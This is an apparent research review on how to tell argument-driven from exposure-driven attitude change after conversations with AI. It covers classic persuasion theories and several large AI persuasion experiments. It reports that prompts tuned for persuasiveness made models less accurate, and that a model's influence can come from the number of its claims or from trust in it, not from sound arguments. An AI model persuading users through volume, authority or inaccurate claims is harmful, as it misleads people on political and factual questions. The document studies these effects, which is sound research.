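# Telling argument-driven from exposure-driven attitude change after AI interaction

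## What has to be told apart

People's attitudes sometimes change after they talk with AI systems. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Compared with a control group, their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That figure is a total effect, which includes all the change regardless of cause, and the causes are harder to identify.

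In a hypothetical case, a city is considering a charge for driving into its centre. Over six months, residents who use a chatbot every day move 10 points towards supporting the charge, while the views of residents who seldom use one don't change. Even if the chatbot caused the shift, at least five explanations would still fit this result.

The users may have weighed the chatbot's account of what such charges had done elsewhere and been convinced by it. Or the charge may have come up so often that it grew familiar. Psychologists distinguish two effects of such repetition. The mere exposure effect is when people like something more because they have encountered it before, and the illusory truth effect is when they believe a statement more for the same reason.

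Perhaps the chatbot kept mentioning that most residents were in favour, and the users went along with the majority. Social proof is movement towards a view because others appear to hold it. Perhaps the users took the chatbot for an authority and accepted its word. A source cue is information about who is speaking, used as a reason to accept or reject what is said. Or perhaps they had grown fond of it. Attachment is an emotional bond with an AI system, shown for example by distress when contact ends. It may change opinions as a close friendship does, when agreeing is part of staying close.

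Each story describes a route, or causal path, by which contact with an AI changes an attitude. Only the story about reasons describes argument-driven change, which depends on the content and strength of the reasons given. The other four describe exposure-driven change, which would occur however good or bad the reasons were. If the chatbot had defended the charge with weak arguments, only the argument-driven change would have been smaller. Several routes can also operate at once, so the 10 points may be the combined effect of several routes, and the share due to each would need to be estimated.

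The literature uses "exposure" in two senses. Often it means only that a person received a message. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way when it describes persuasiveness as the power to produce effects "beyond mere exposure", meaning beyond the mere fact of having read something. The word can also mean repeated contact and the specific effect that contact has on liking or belief. Someone who reads a superb argument once has been exposed only in the first sense. Exposure-driven change is broader than either sense, since it also includes social proof, source cues and attachment.

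Attitudes also have to be told apart from beliefs and values. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines attitudes as the general evaluations people hold of themselves, other people, objects and issues. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that the charge will cut traffic by a fifth. A value is a standard for what matters, for instance that clean air should come before cheap driving. Support for the charge is an attitude that draws on both.

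Changes in factual belief are easier to test than changes in values, because researchers can check them against the facts. They can count the cars and see whether users' beliefs moved closer to the count, but no count can settle whether clean air should come first. What works as an argument also depends on a person's values. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in mountain country above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. Medical facts in the list are the argument for smokers over fifty who worry about their health, while the picture is the argument for teenage smokers who want to look tough, because they are buying an image. So a researcher who wants to know whether reasons changed someone's values cannot decide beforehand which parts of a message are reasons without assuming that the person holds certain values.

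### Two processes or one

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is one of two theories that have organised most research on these questions. Elaboration is their term for how carefully a person thinks about information relevant to the issue. It ranges from no thought at all to scrutiny of every argument, depending on the person's motivation (will this affect me?) and ability (do I have the time and knowledge, and can I concentrate?). When elaboration is high, persuasion takes what they call the central route. The person compares each argument with what he or she already knows, and the favourable or unfavourable thoughts this produces determine the attitude. When elaboration is low, persuasion takes the peripheral route, and the attitude depends on a peripheral cue. Such a cue is anything in the situation that can change people's attitudes without their processing the arguments,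 such as an attractive speaker or a pleasant tune. These routes are broader than the causal paths in the story of the driving charge, several of which belong to the peripheral route. Thinking on the central route can still be biased, because people can think hard but mainly of points for the side they prefer.

The other theory, the heuristic-systematic model, comes from the psychologist Shelly Chaiken. People processing systematically study the arguments and judge whether they support the conclusion. People processing heuristically apply rules of thumb, such as that experts are usually right, that people generally agree with those they like, or that a view most listeners reject is probably wrong. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe this second mode as relatively automatic, since it works even in people who are neither motivated nor able to think about the topic. The main difference from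 Petty and Cacioppo's model, in which cues lose influence as people scrutinize the arguments more, is that both modes can operate together. Their effects may add up or conflict, or one mode may bias the other, as when an expert's name makes the same argument look better. In that last case, the 10 points are hard to divide neatly, because the source affects how people judge the arguments.

Both theories predict that involvement changes what people respond to, and the early experiments supported this. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, presented students with an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no difference.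 Students who expected to discuss something else changed their opinions more when the administrator was likable, regardless of the number of arguments.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman pointed out a flaw in varying the number of arguments in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). A reader can notice that six arguments are a lot without thinking about any of them, so the number may itself be a cue. They therefore held the number at eight and varied the quality. Their 145 students heard a case for compulsory final examinations, backed either by statistics or by anecdotes and opinions, and attributed either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a high-school class. The quality of the arguments mattered more when the examinations might start the following year, and the source mattered more when they were ten years away.

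Students in that experiment also rated how qualified the speaker was on an 11-point scale. They gave the prestigious source 6.8 and the high-school class 5.7. Those who heard strong arguments gave the speaker 7.6, and those who heard weak ones 4.9. Argument quality therefore affected the speaker's perceived expertise more than the identity of the source did. A chatbot that argues well will presumably gain authority in the same way, so even an experiment that changes only its arguments is likely to alter the source cue too.

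The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argue in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people reason from either to a conclusion in the same if-then way. On this view, which they call the unimodel, there are not two processes to separate. In their example, two listeners reason the same way from different premises after Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One believes that whatever thins the ozone layer should be banned, learns that freon does, and concludes that it should be banned. The other believes that experts' opinions are valid, learns that Dr Smith is an expert, and reaches the same conclusion.

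Kruglanski and Thompson argue that involvement made arguments count for more and cues for less because the experimenters had made the cues easy to process and the arguments hard. In all thirteen leading studies they examined from the two traditions, the cue was easier to process, usually because it was much shorter, and it never came after the arguments. They note that cue and arguments were about equally long in two of the studies, including Chaiken's of 1980. If difficulty explains the pattern, involvement should make a long cue count for more and a short argument count for less.

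In the first experiment, students read a one-page résumé establishing the speaker's expertise or lack of it. On a scale from −4 to 4, students whom the proposal would affect rated it 0.22 when it came from the expert and −0.95 when it came from the non-expert. The source made no reliable difference to unaffected students, which is the opposite of the classic result. In another experiment, rehearsing a nine-digit number eliminated the expert's advantage when readers had the full résumé, but not when they had two sentences about him. The last experiment tested arguments instead of the source, giving 174 students two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones. The quality of the short arguments influenced students with little at stake, while the quality of the long ones influenced students with a lot at stake.

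These results undermine any simple equation of careful thought with arguments and careless thought with cues, but they are less decisive against the two-process theories themselves. In all three experiments with a long résumé, distracted or uninvolved readers agreed with the expert less, on average, than with the non-expert, which neither side predicts. Kruglanski and Thompson also found that the résumé worked by prompting general thoughts about the issue and new arguments that were not in the message. They decline to count this as central processing, because researchers had measured central processing by thoughts about the arguments presented. Yet Petty and Cacioppo's definition of elaboration explicitly includes people's own ideas, so a defender can claim the finding for the older model. The last experiment is harder for that model to explain, since it involved no cue.

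The dispute was never settled. Kruglanski and Thompson's article drew fifteen commentaries, including Petty's and Chaiken's. A later comparison, *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?*, supported the two-process view, concluding that the single-process view explains nothing the elaboration likelihood model cannot. Research on AI has mostly adopted the older terms without testing them. Dalmiere and colleagues introduce their study of 835 participants with both two-process models, but then measure how far attitudes moved, which cannot show which process moved them.

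This disagreement affects what evidence could show whether arguments or cues changed a user's attitude. If the two-process theories are right, the change probably came from arguments if the user was attentive and motivated, and from cues if the user was distracted. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, the user's state of mind can't show this unless cues and arguments are equally hard to take in, which is unlikely in everyday chatbot use. A source cue built up over months of mostly helpful answers seems closer to the one-page résumé than to the two-sentence introduction, so it may sway attentive users in particular.

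The two routes can still be separated under the single-process view. Even if reasons and cues pass through the same mental process, a researcher can change one while leaving the other alone, as Kruglanski and Thompson did. Argument-driven change is defined by what the change depends on, so the definition applies however many mental processes there are. Some of the five stories are also hard to write as syllogisms. For example, Petty and Cacioppo cite mere-exposure studies in which experimenters flashed polygons too briefly for people to notice them. These studies contain no argument and nothing that anyone could use as a premise.

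### Present, strong, sound

If reasons did turn out to matter for the driving charge, that finding could mean that the chatbot gave arguments, that the arguments were strong, or that they were sound.

The presence of arguments is the least informative sign that they drove the change. Petty and Cacioppo suggest that a teenage non-smoker might come to like the cigarette brand in their advertisement simply because twenty reasons seem like a lot. That change would be exposure-driven even though arguments were present. The same doubt applies to a prominent result about chatbots. Simon reports that models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive. Users may have weighed those facts, or they may have been impressed that there were so many.

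Strength is how convincing an argument is when people think about it. Petty and Cacioppo measure it by asking people to think about a message, and they call the message strong if the thoughts are mostly favourable. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes the central prediction, that strong arguments persuade people who think about them, true by definition. The objection is a problem for using strength to explain persuasion. It matters less when researchers use strength only to detect which route persuasion took, provided that the people who rate the arguments are not the people whose attitudes are being studied.

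An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion, and the standard measure of strength does not test for this. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that an experimenter may have to fabricate information to get strong arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), a two-stage Dutch study, examined how far strength and soundness differ in practice. In the first stage, two judges assessed the classic examination arguments using a checklist from argumentation theory, with questions such as whether some other cause could explain the result. The strong arguments failed on 3 per cent of the answers and the weak ones on 25 per cent, so in that material the persuasive arguments were also the better ones.

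In the second stage, the researchers planted flaws in one version of their message. This version credited a new oral examination with a 34 per cent rise in grades, but mentioned that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. It also claimed, on the word of a teacher, that the examination improved teaching. Students who read the flawed version ended up no less favourable than students who read the clean one, even when the examination was coming to their own university. They had read the arguments and had them in mind, but only two of the 302 thoughts that participants wrote down concerned the flaws. With 60 participants in four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People may also find it easier to notice that a promised benefit isn't worth having than to notice flaws in the evidence for it.

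A finding that users responded to the chatbot's reasons would therefore not show whether those reasons were good. Someone would still have to read the conversations and check the claims, whether or not legitimate influence requires sound arguments.

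## Varying the arguments while the rest of the conversation stays the same

The most direct way to find out whether reasons changed people's minds is to give different people different reasons and keep the rest of the conversation the same. To study the driving charge this way, a researcher would randomly assign residents to four groups. The control group has a neutral chat about an unrelated topic such as pets, which shows how much opinions drift when people simply talk to an AI and answer the same question twice. In the bare-assertion group, the chatbot supports the charge in several wordings but never gives a reason. The other two groups hear reasons for the charge, weak ones in one group and strong ones in the other.

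The table gives two invented sets of results. Each figure is the change in support for the charge compared with the neutral chat.

| | Bare assertion | Weak reasons | Strong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength matters | +3 | +3 | +10 |
| The presence of reasons matters | +3 | +9 | +10 |

Strong reasons have a total effect of 10 points in both rows, so comparing only the strong-reasons group with the control group would not distinguish the rows. If strength matters, weak reasons add nothing to bare assertion and strong reasons add 7 points. Those 7 points are argument-driven change, and any chatbot that took the same side would have produced the other 3. If presence matters, residents respond to getting reasons at all, and only 1 point depends on how good the reasons are. The other 9 points are exposure-driven, even though many of these residents would sincerely report that the arguments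 convinced them.

The bare-assertion group is needed because weak reasons can put people off. The difference between strong and weak reasons measures the effect of strength, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from weak reasons backfiring. Suppose strong reasons moved residents by 10 points, bare assertion by 3, and weak reasons by 0. Of the 10-point gap between strong and weak reasons, 3 points would come from the weak reasons putting people off.

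The comparison also fails if the strong reasons come in longer, warmer or better-written messages, because people may respond to any of these qualities. Researchers can match printed messages by editing them, but a chatbot composes its replies during the conversation, so they have to control it through instructions. They can write the reasons in advance, give each version the same number of them, use one model with the same instructions about tone for every group, and fill out the bare-assertion version with questions about the resident's journeys.

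Message length is hard to control. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, instructed several models to write messages as short as those of human debaters, but some wrote too much and others too little, so they reset the requested length every day. If E is the debaters' average, M the model's average so far and p the share of the planned sample already collected, the next request is (E − pM) / (1 − p) words. For example, if the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 61 halfway through the sample, the next request is 41. This matches only the averages, so a model could still write more to people who object than to people who agree.

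None of the AI experiments described below had all four groups, but each made some of the comparisons.

### Taking the reasons out

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of why conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories, comes closest to a comparison with bare assertion. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence for it, and an AI condensed the description into one statement. The participant rated the statement's truth from 0 to 100, had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, and rated the statement again. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans went through one of eight versions of this procedure. In the baseline version, the AI argued against the theory with reasons and evidence. Each of the other versions changed one feature of the baseline.

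| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
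| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the statement before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The AI could not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under that prompt, the model was not allowed to use counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other strategy based on reasons, but it had to be clear that it believed the theory was false. An earlier version of *Just the facts* described the effect without counterevidence as null. In the current version, the effect is small but distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.3 points. Some of it may be drift, because the first experiment had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. In a second experiment, which had such a group and used 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell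 by 1.4 points after the unrelated chat.

The results in the other rows are similar, but the comparisons could have missed smaller differences. Each had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference from the baseline of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. So the AI can have a large effect without seeming neutral or writing at length, but either feature might still contribute a few points.

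The ban also changed more than the reasons GPT-4 gave. Without evidence, the model turned to analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91 per cent of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. If these appeals irritated believers, the gap of 7 points overstates what the facts contributed. A loss of warmth can't explain the gap, though, because the AI built as much rapport under the ban as in the baseline. It built much less in the Just-the-Facts and Concise versions, where belief fell at least as far. Costello and colleagues describe "facts" as a bundle of specific claims, citations and precision, and their prompt removed all of these at once.

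The falls of 3.8 and 10.9 points resemble the two ends of the invented results, but no group received weak counterevidence, which would be the middle case. Believers may have responded to the merit of the evidence or only to its amount, which averaged 26 factual claims in a baseline conversation. A mediator analysis also linked factual rebuttal to larger falls in belief, but it does not distinguish between these explanations either.

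There is some indirect evidence that the merit of the arguments matters. If people respond to how good the evidence is, those who think opinions should follow evidence ought to change more. They did in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where the effect was 3.7 points larger for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about this attitude. Participants filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded could have changed their answers, but this is less likely because people who had argued with the AI scored about the same as the control group.

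### Advice without reasons

Giving reasons for the advice made no difference in an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), reported in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Subjects judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley to save five people. Before judging, they read a short exchange in which an adviser answered whether one should sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers used two real answers from ChatGPT, one for the sacrifice and one against, each with one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. For half the subjects, they deleted the argument and left the advice unchanged. They also varied whether subjects believed that the advice came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor".

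The analysis covered the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. When ChatGPT gave reasons, 70 per cent of those it advised to push thought that pushing was right, compared with 27 per cent of those it advised against pushing, a gap of 43 points. Without reasons, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, a gap of 54 points. For the moral adviser, the gap was 57 points with reasons and 59 without. Each combination had only about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from giving reasons. A large benefit is unlikely, since both gaps were wider without reasons.

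Readers seem to have noticed the arguments. People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility, on a scale from 0 to 6, at an average of 4.3 when it came with reasons and 3.5 when it did not. The arguments made the advice look better but did not increase the share of people who took it, so in terms of the four-group design, bare assertion already produced the full effect.

The difference in format probably doesn't explain why reasons mattered so much to conspiracy believers and so little here, although Krügel and colleagues used a single message and Costello and colleagues a conversation. The second conspiracy experiment included a group who read one message from the AI and could not reply. Their belief fell by about 10 points more than the control group's, which was 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. The explanation may instead be that this message answered the reasons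 the reader had just given, whereas ChatGPT's argument about the trolley was the same for everyone.

Another difference is that conspiracy theories concern facts. Evidence can bear on whether a moon landing took place, but no fact about the trolley problem is in dispute, so an argument can only change how much weight people give to things they already know. This may well be part of the explanation, but facts can change more than factual beliefs. The British experiments described below found that facts were also the most effective material for changing attitudes to policies.

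Krügel and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that a dilemma is a burden and people accept any advice that relieves them of it. The journal version, *Justification optional*, puts this more cautiously, suggesting that advice might offer "an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma". Conspiracy believers had no such burden. Their belief initially averaged 82 out of 100, so a bare contradiction had to overcome a settled opinion. However, people are not evenly torn about the bridge. Most oppose pushing, yet about three-quarters of those advised to push thought it right. The experiment did not record anyone's opinion before the advice, so we can't check whether those who followed it had been undecided.

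It is also possible that readers who got only the advice were still weighing reasons. The question put to ChatGPT mentioned one life and five lives, which gave them the main argument for pushing. They could easily supply the argument against, that one shouldn't kill an innocent stranger. Few conspiracy believers could supply, for example, the temperature that steel reaches in a burning building. A bare-assertion group is therefore informative only when people can't easily think of the reasons on their own.

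The driving charge would make a better test because it raises both a factual question, about traffic, and a value question, about clean air. A researcher could record residents' opinions on both, then send each resident one message with or without reasons. If relief from a dilemma is the explanation, a message without reasons should work as well as one with them for undecided residents on both questions. If the explanation is the difference between facts and values, reasons should matter for traffic but not for clean air, however sure the residents were. The researcher could afterwards ask residents to list the reasons they had thought of, to see how many had supplied their own.

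### The number of claims

The largest experiments on AI persuasion varied the kind of material the AI used. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports these experiments, which are the British ones Simon describes. About 42,000 people took part, and because some had more than one conversation, they gave 76,977 responses. Early versions of the paper give that second figure as the number of participants. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for stories, arguments that appeal to the person's moral values, or facts and evidence.

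The prompt for facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points, and the prompt that appealed to moral values did worse than the basic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call its information density. Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive, by 0.30 points for each additional claim (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion across the prompts was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. This is good evidence that persuasion rises with the number of claims on average, but it leaves the strength of the correlation very uncertain. At 0.05, the number of claims a prompt produces would be almost useless for predicting how persuasive it is.

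The researchers randomised the prompt, and a prompt that asks for facts may also keep the AI closer to the topic or make its answers more confident. The slope also leaves much of the persuasion unexplained. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved people by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the claims account for 1.7 of those points. Extending the line to zero claims is risky, but it implies that a chatbot could move people by more than 7 points without making a single checkable claim. Some of that effect might come from reasons that no one can fact-check, such as appeals to fairness, and some from something other than reasons.

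Contests with human experts in 2026 further challenged the idea that claims matter. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, argue for British policy positions in text chats. The people they were trying to persuade did not know whether the persuader was human. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The AI was more persuasive, and it still led by 4.1 points against 43 of the debaters after they had spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

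The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the speed and message length of the debaters, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned from it each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by about half as much.

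These limits changed speed, length and number of claims together, and also made the AI seem more human. They show that the volume of what the AI writes matters, but not which aspect of volume. When the researchers analysed the number of claims and words together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This is correlational evidence that claims matter more than length.

The Concise version of the conspiracy conversation is compatible with this finding, even though the AI wrote half as much with no measured loss of persuasion. The number of claims fell only from 26 to 18. In the contests, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. The limits in the contests cut the claims by two-thirds and reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the lost claims were the whole cause, halving the number of claims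 would reduce the effect by about 2.6 points, and the smaller cut in the Concise version would reduce it by about 1.5, which the conspiracy experiment could not have detected.

### What conversation adds to the arguments

An experiment can also be built the other way round, with the arguments held constant while the form of the exchange varies. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did this with 3,681 Americans in two experiments, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways:

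- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation with direct arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI encouraged participants to find their own grounds for changing their minds

The researchers expected persuasion to increase in that order because they thought interaction would make people think harder about the arguments. They also used machine learning to compare the texts and found that the arguments were similar in content across the groups.

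All four approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor interaction had a clear advantage, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points. Tailoring also made little difference in the British experiments, adding less than half a point. But in those experiments, talking with GPT-4o persuaded people 2.9 points (41 per cent) more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.6 points (52 per cent).

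Both results could be right even if conversation has the same proportional advantage everywhere. If conversation generally adds 41 to 52 per cent to a message's effect, it would add only 1 to 2 points to messages as weak as those in the American experiments. Most of that range is below the smallest difference that Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect.

The arguments also differed, which matters more for separating the routes. Argyle and colleagues kept them similar, but in the British experiments the AI could keep adding claims for an average of seven turns, while the static message was limited to 200 words. Conversation may have persuaded better because it gave people more reasons, or because it could answer their objections. If so, the advantage came from the arguments and would disappear if the arguments were equal, which is roughly what happened in the American experiments.

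A yoked design would test this. After each conversation, a different participant with a similar opinion would read all the AI's claims from it as one continuous text. If the readers changed as much as the people who talked to the AI, the back-and-forth would have no effect beyond that of the content. The single message about conspiracy theories comes close to this test but is inconclusive. It produced an estimated 79 per cent of the full effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 per cent, and the researchers did not match its claims to those in the conversations.

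### Merit or quantity

Adding claims can persuade people who weigh none of them, as with the twenty reasons in Petty and Cacioppo's cigarette advertisement. In their report on the contests, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule this out. They offer three explanations for why more claims might persuade more. Each claim may add a little persuasion. A longer list may be more likely to include the one claim that convinces a particular person. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a cue that the case is strong. Only the third explanation is plainly exposure-driven.

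They also raise the possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity for counterarguing, which means thinking of objections while receiving a message. This case would be hard to classify. People would be following the arguments, but weak arguments would succeed because people had too little time to find the flaws.

A claim's accuracy does not show whether argument or exposure changed someone's attitude, because a false claim can still be a strong argument. The prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, but the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the experiments, cautions that this does not mean false claims are more persuasive than true ones.

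An experiment that varies the number of arguments and their strength separately would settle the question. Petty and Cacioppo ran one in 1984, giving students three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for compulsory final examinations. When the examinations would not affect the students, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. When the examinations would affect them, adding strong arguments made the case more persuasive, but adding weak ones did not. So with the same texts, the number of arguments worked as a cue for some students and as additional evidence for others.

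In the driving charge example, a chatbot would give residents either five or twenty-five claims, all weak or all strong. Suppose five weak claims move people by 3 points and five strong ones by 6. If merit explains the effect of quantity, twenty-five strong claims might move people by 10 points, while twenty-five weak ones would still move them by about 3. If quantity is a cue, the extra twenty claims should add about as much to the weak set as to the strong one, giving perhaps 7 and 10 points. A study that used only strong claims would show an increase from 6 to 10 points in either case, so it could not distinguish the two explanations. Current research on AI has this limitation.

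The two versions would need the same length and pace, which leaves a five-claim message more room to explain each claim. Those explanations may make the claims stronger, so independent raters would have to judge the claims as they appear in the finished messages. A further group could receive just one strong claim, chosen to answer the resident's stated reason for opposing the charge. If that claim changed attitudes nearly as much as twenty-five did, long lists probably work because they include the right claim.

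The design should also take residents' own stakes into account. If the number of arguments acts as a cue, its effect should be largest among people who never drive into the centre and have little reason to read closely. The two-process theories and Kruglanski and Thompson's single-route view both predict this, because the length of a list is easy to take in.

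## Checking that each manipulation changed what it was meant to change

A manipulation check tests whether an experimental treatment changed what it was meant to change. If some residents get weak reasons for the driving charge and others get strong ones, comparing them shows the effect of argument strength only if nothing else that could sway them differed. Researchers often check only that the intended variable changed. To tell argument-driven from exposure-driven attitude change, they also have to show that rival variables such as trust and warmth did not change.

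The table gives invented results for two of the groups. Apart from the last row, the figures are ratings from 0 to 100.

| | Weak reasons | Strong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the arguments, rated by outsiders | 35 | 70 |
| Residents' trust in the chatbot | 50 | 62 |
| Residents' rating of the chatbot's warmth | 55 | 63 |
| Change in support for the charge | +3 | +10 |

The arguments did differ in strength. Because the researcher assigned residents at random, we can also conclude that the strong version as a whole caused 7 points more change than the weak one, but some of that difference may have come from something other than the arguments.

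The extra trust may have come from the arguments themselves, since people think more highly of a speaker who argues well. In that case the change still depends on the strength of the reasons, so it is argument-driven even if the added trust produced some of it. But the model may also have written friendlier sentences when it had better material, which would make warmth another possible cause of the change, and the table would look the same in either case.

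Adding a group that hears the weak reasons in the friendlier wording could help. If warmth in that group reached 63 and support rose by 4 points instead of 3, the wording would account for about 1 of the 7 points, assuming it has the same effect alongside strong reasons.

Finding no clear difference in a rival variable doesn't show that the manipulation left it unchanged. If the estimated gap in trust is 2 points, with an interval from −6 to 10, the true gap could be almost as large as the one in the table. The researcher has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and recruit enough people to rule out a gap of that size.

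### Checks on the text and checks on the person

Outsiders who read the arguments rated their strength, while the residents rated trust and warmth. A check on the text examines what the chatbot wrote, for instance by counting its claims or having people rate its arguments without knowing which group each message came from. Argyle and colleagues did this when they compared the arguments in their four groups. A check on the person asks participants how much they felt they had learned or how good the arguments seemed.

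Counting claims is the most developed check on the text. In the British experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the fact-checkable claims from every message, for a total of 466,769 claims. To validate the method, they hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages, chosen so that the number of claims was spread evenly from 0 to 10. The model's counts correlated with the average of the two human counts at 0.87. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.84.

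Those correlations are high, but they show only that the two counts rise and fall together. If GPT-4o had found exactly half as many claims as the humans in every message, the correlation would have been perfect, but the effect would have been 0.15 points per claim by the human count instead of 0.30. An even spread of messages also tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. All 198 messages came from GPT-4o, so the test did not cover the other models in the experiments.

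The same measurements show why checking only the intended change is not enough. As intended, the prompt for facts and evidence led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more claims, with more than 25 per conversation against fewer than 10 under other prompts. But the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent, so comparing the prompts does not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

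Blind ratings have a different weakness, because raters' own opinions about driving charges can bias their judgments. The researcher can reduce this bias by recruiting equal numbers of supporters and opponents and having every rater judge both weak and strong arguments.

### What participants' ratings can establish

O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues that participants' perceptions cannot establish whether a message has the property it was designed to have. O'Keefe imagines a researcher who compares a long message with a short one and then asks readers how long theirs seemed. Even if the readers noticed no difference, one message would still be longer than the other.

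Perceived length might still be a mediator of the persuasive effect of long messages, meaning a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. O'Keefe complains that researchers use such measures to check their messages and then ignore the measures. For example, studies of guilt appeals commonly reported that one message made people feel guiltier than another, and whether it persuaded them more, but not whether the people who felt guiltier were the ones who changed their minds.

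Argument strength is harder to check than length because it is defined by its effect on people. O'Keefe objects that a writer who wants to produce a strong argument can learn nothing more useful from such a definition than to find one that people respond to well. Ratings by outsiders don't identify what made the arguments strong either, so the researcher should also describe how the texts differ. For example, the strong reasons might cite traffic counts from named cities, while the weak ones quote a single shopkeeper.

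Persuasion can also raise an argument's perceived quality. People who like a conclusion tend to rate the arguments for it as better, partly because of what they think about while reading. A supporter of the charge who reads that traffic fell by a fifth in another city may remember the queue outside the school, while an opponent may think of how that city is different. People also judge evidence by what they already believe, which can be reasonable. Someone with good grounds for thinking that charges reduce traffic has some reason to trust a study that finds the same and to doubt one that doesn't.

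As a result, exposure-driven change can raise an argument's ratings. Suppose supporters rate an argument 70 out of 100 and opponents rate it 45. If repetition alone turned a fifth of the opponents into supporters, and these converts rated the argument as other supporters do, the average rating among the original opponents would rise by 5 points even though the argument was the same.

*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two data sets on fear appeals, with 202 and 204 people, and the results favoured the view that seeing a message as effective leads to persuasion. But both data sets were cross-sectional, with each person measured only once, so the inferred order depends on the statistical model's assumptions. A stronger test would change people's attitudes without giving reasons, for example by repetition, and then ask them to rate an argument they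 had not seen.

### Eight strategies and seven sets of questions

Checks on the person are more useful when they also cover the rival mechanisms. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report such a check in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In the second of their two experiments, which had 9,950 participants in the UK, AI models used one of eight strategies to try to persuade people to sign real petitions. Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced each of seven psychological mechanisms, one for each strategy except the combined one.

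| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Set of questions with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Emotion |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | Planning |
| Identity labelling | Portray the person as someone who acts on their values | Identity |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person step by step to a pledge | Commitment |
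| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine regretting inaction | Regret |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | Issue information |
| Information about impact | Show that individual actions have measurable results | Impact |
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | None of its own; raised scores on nearly all |

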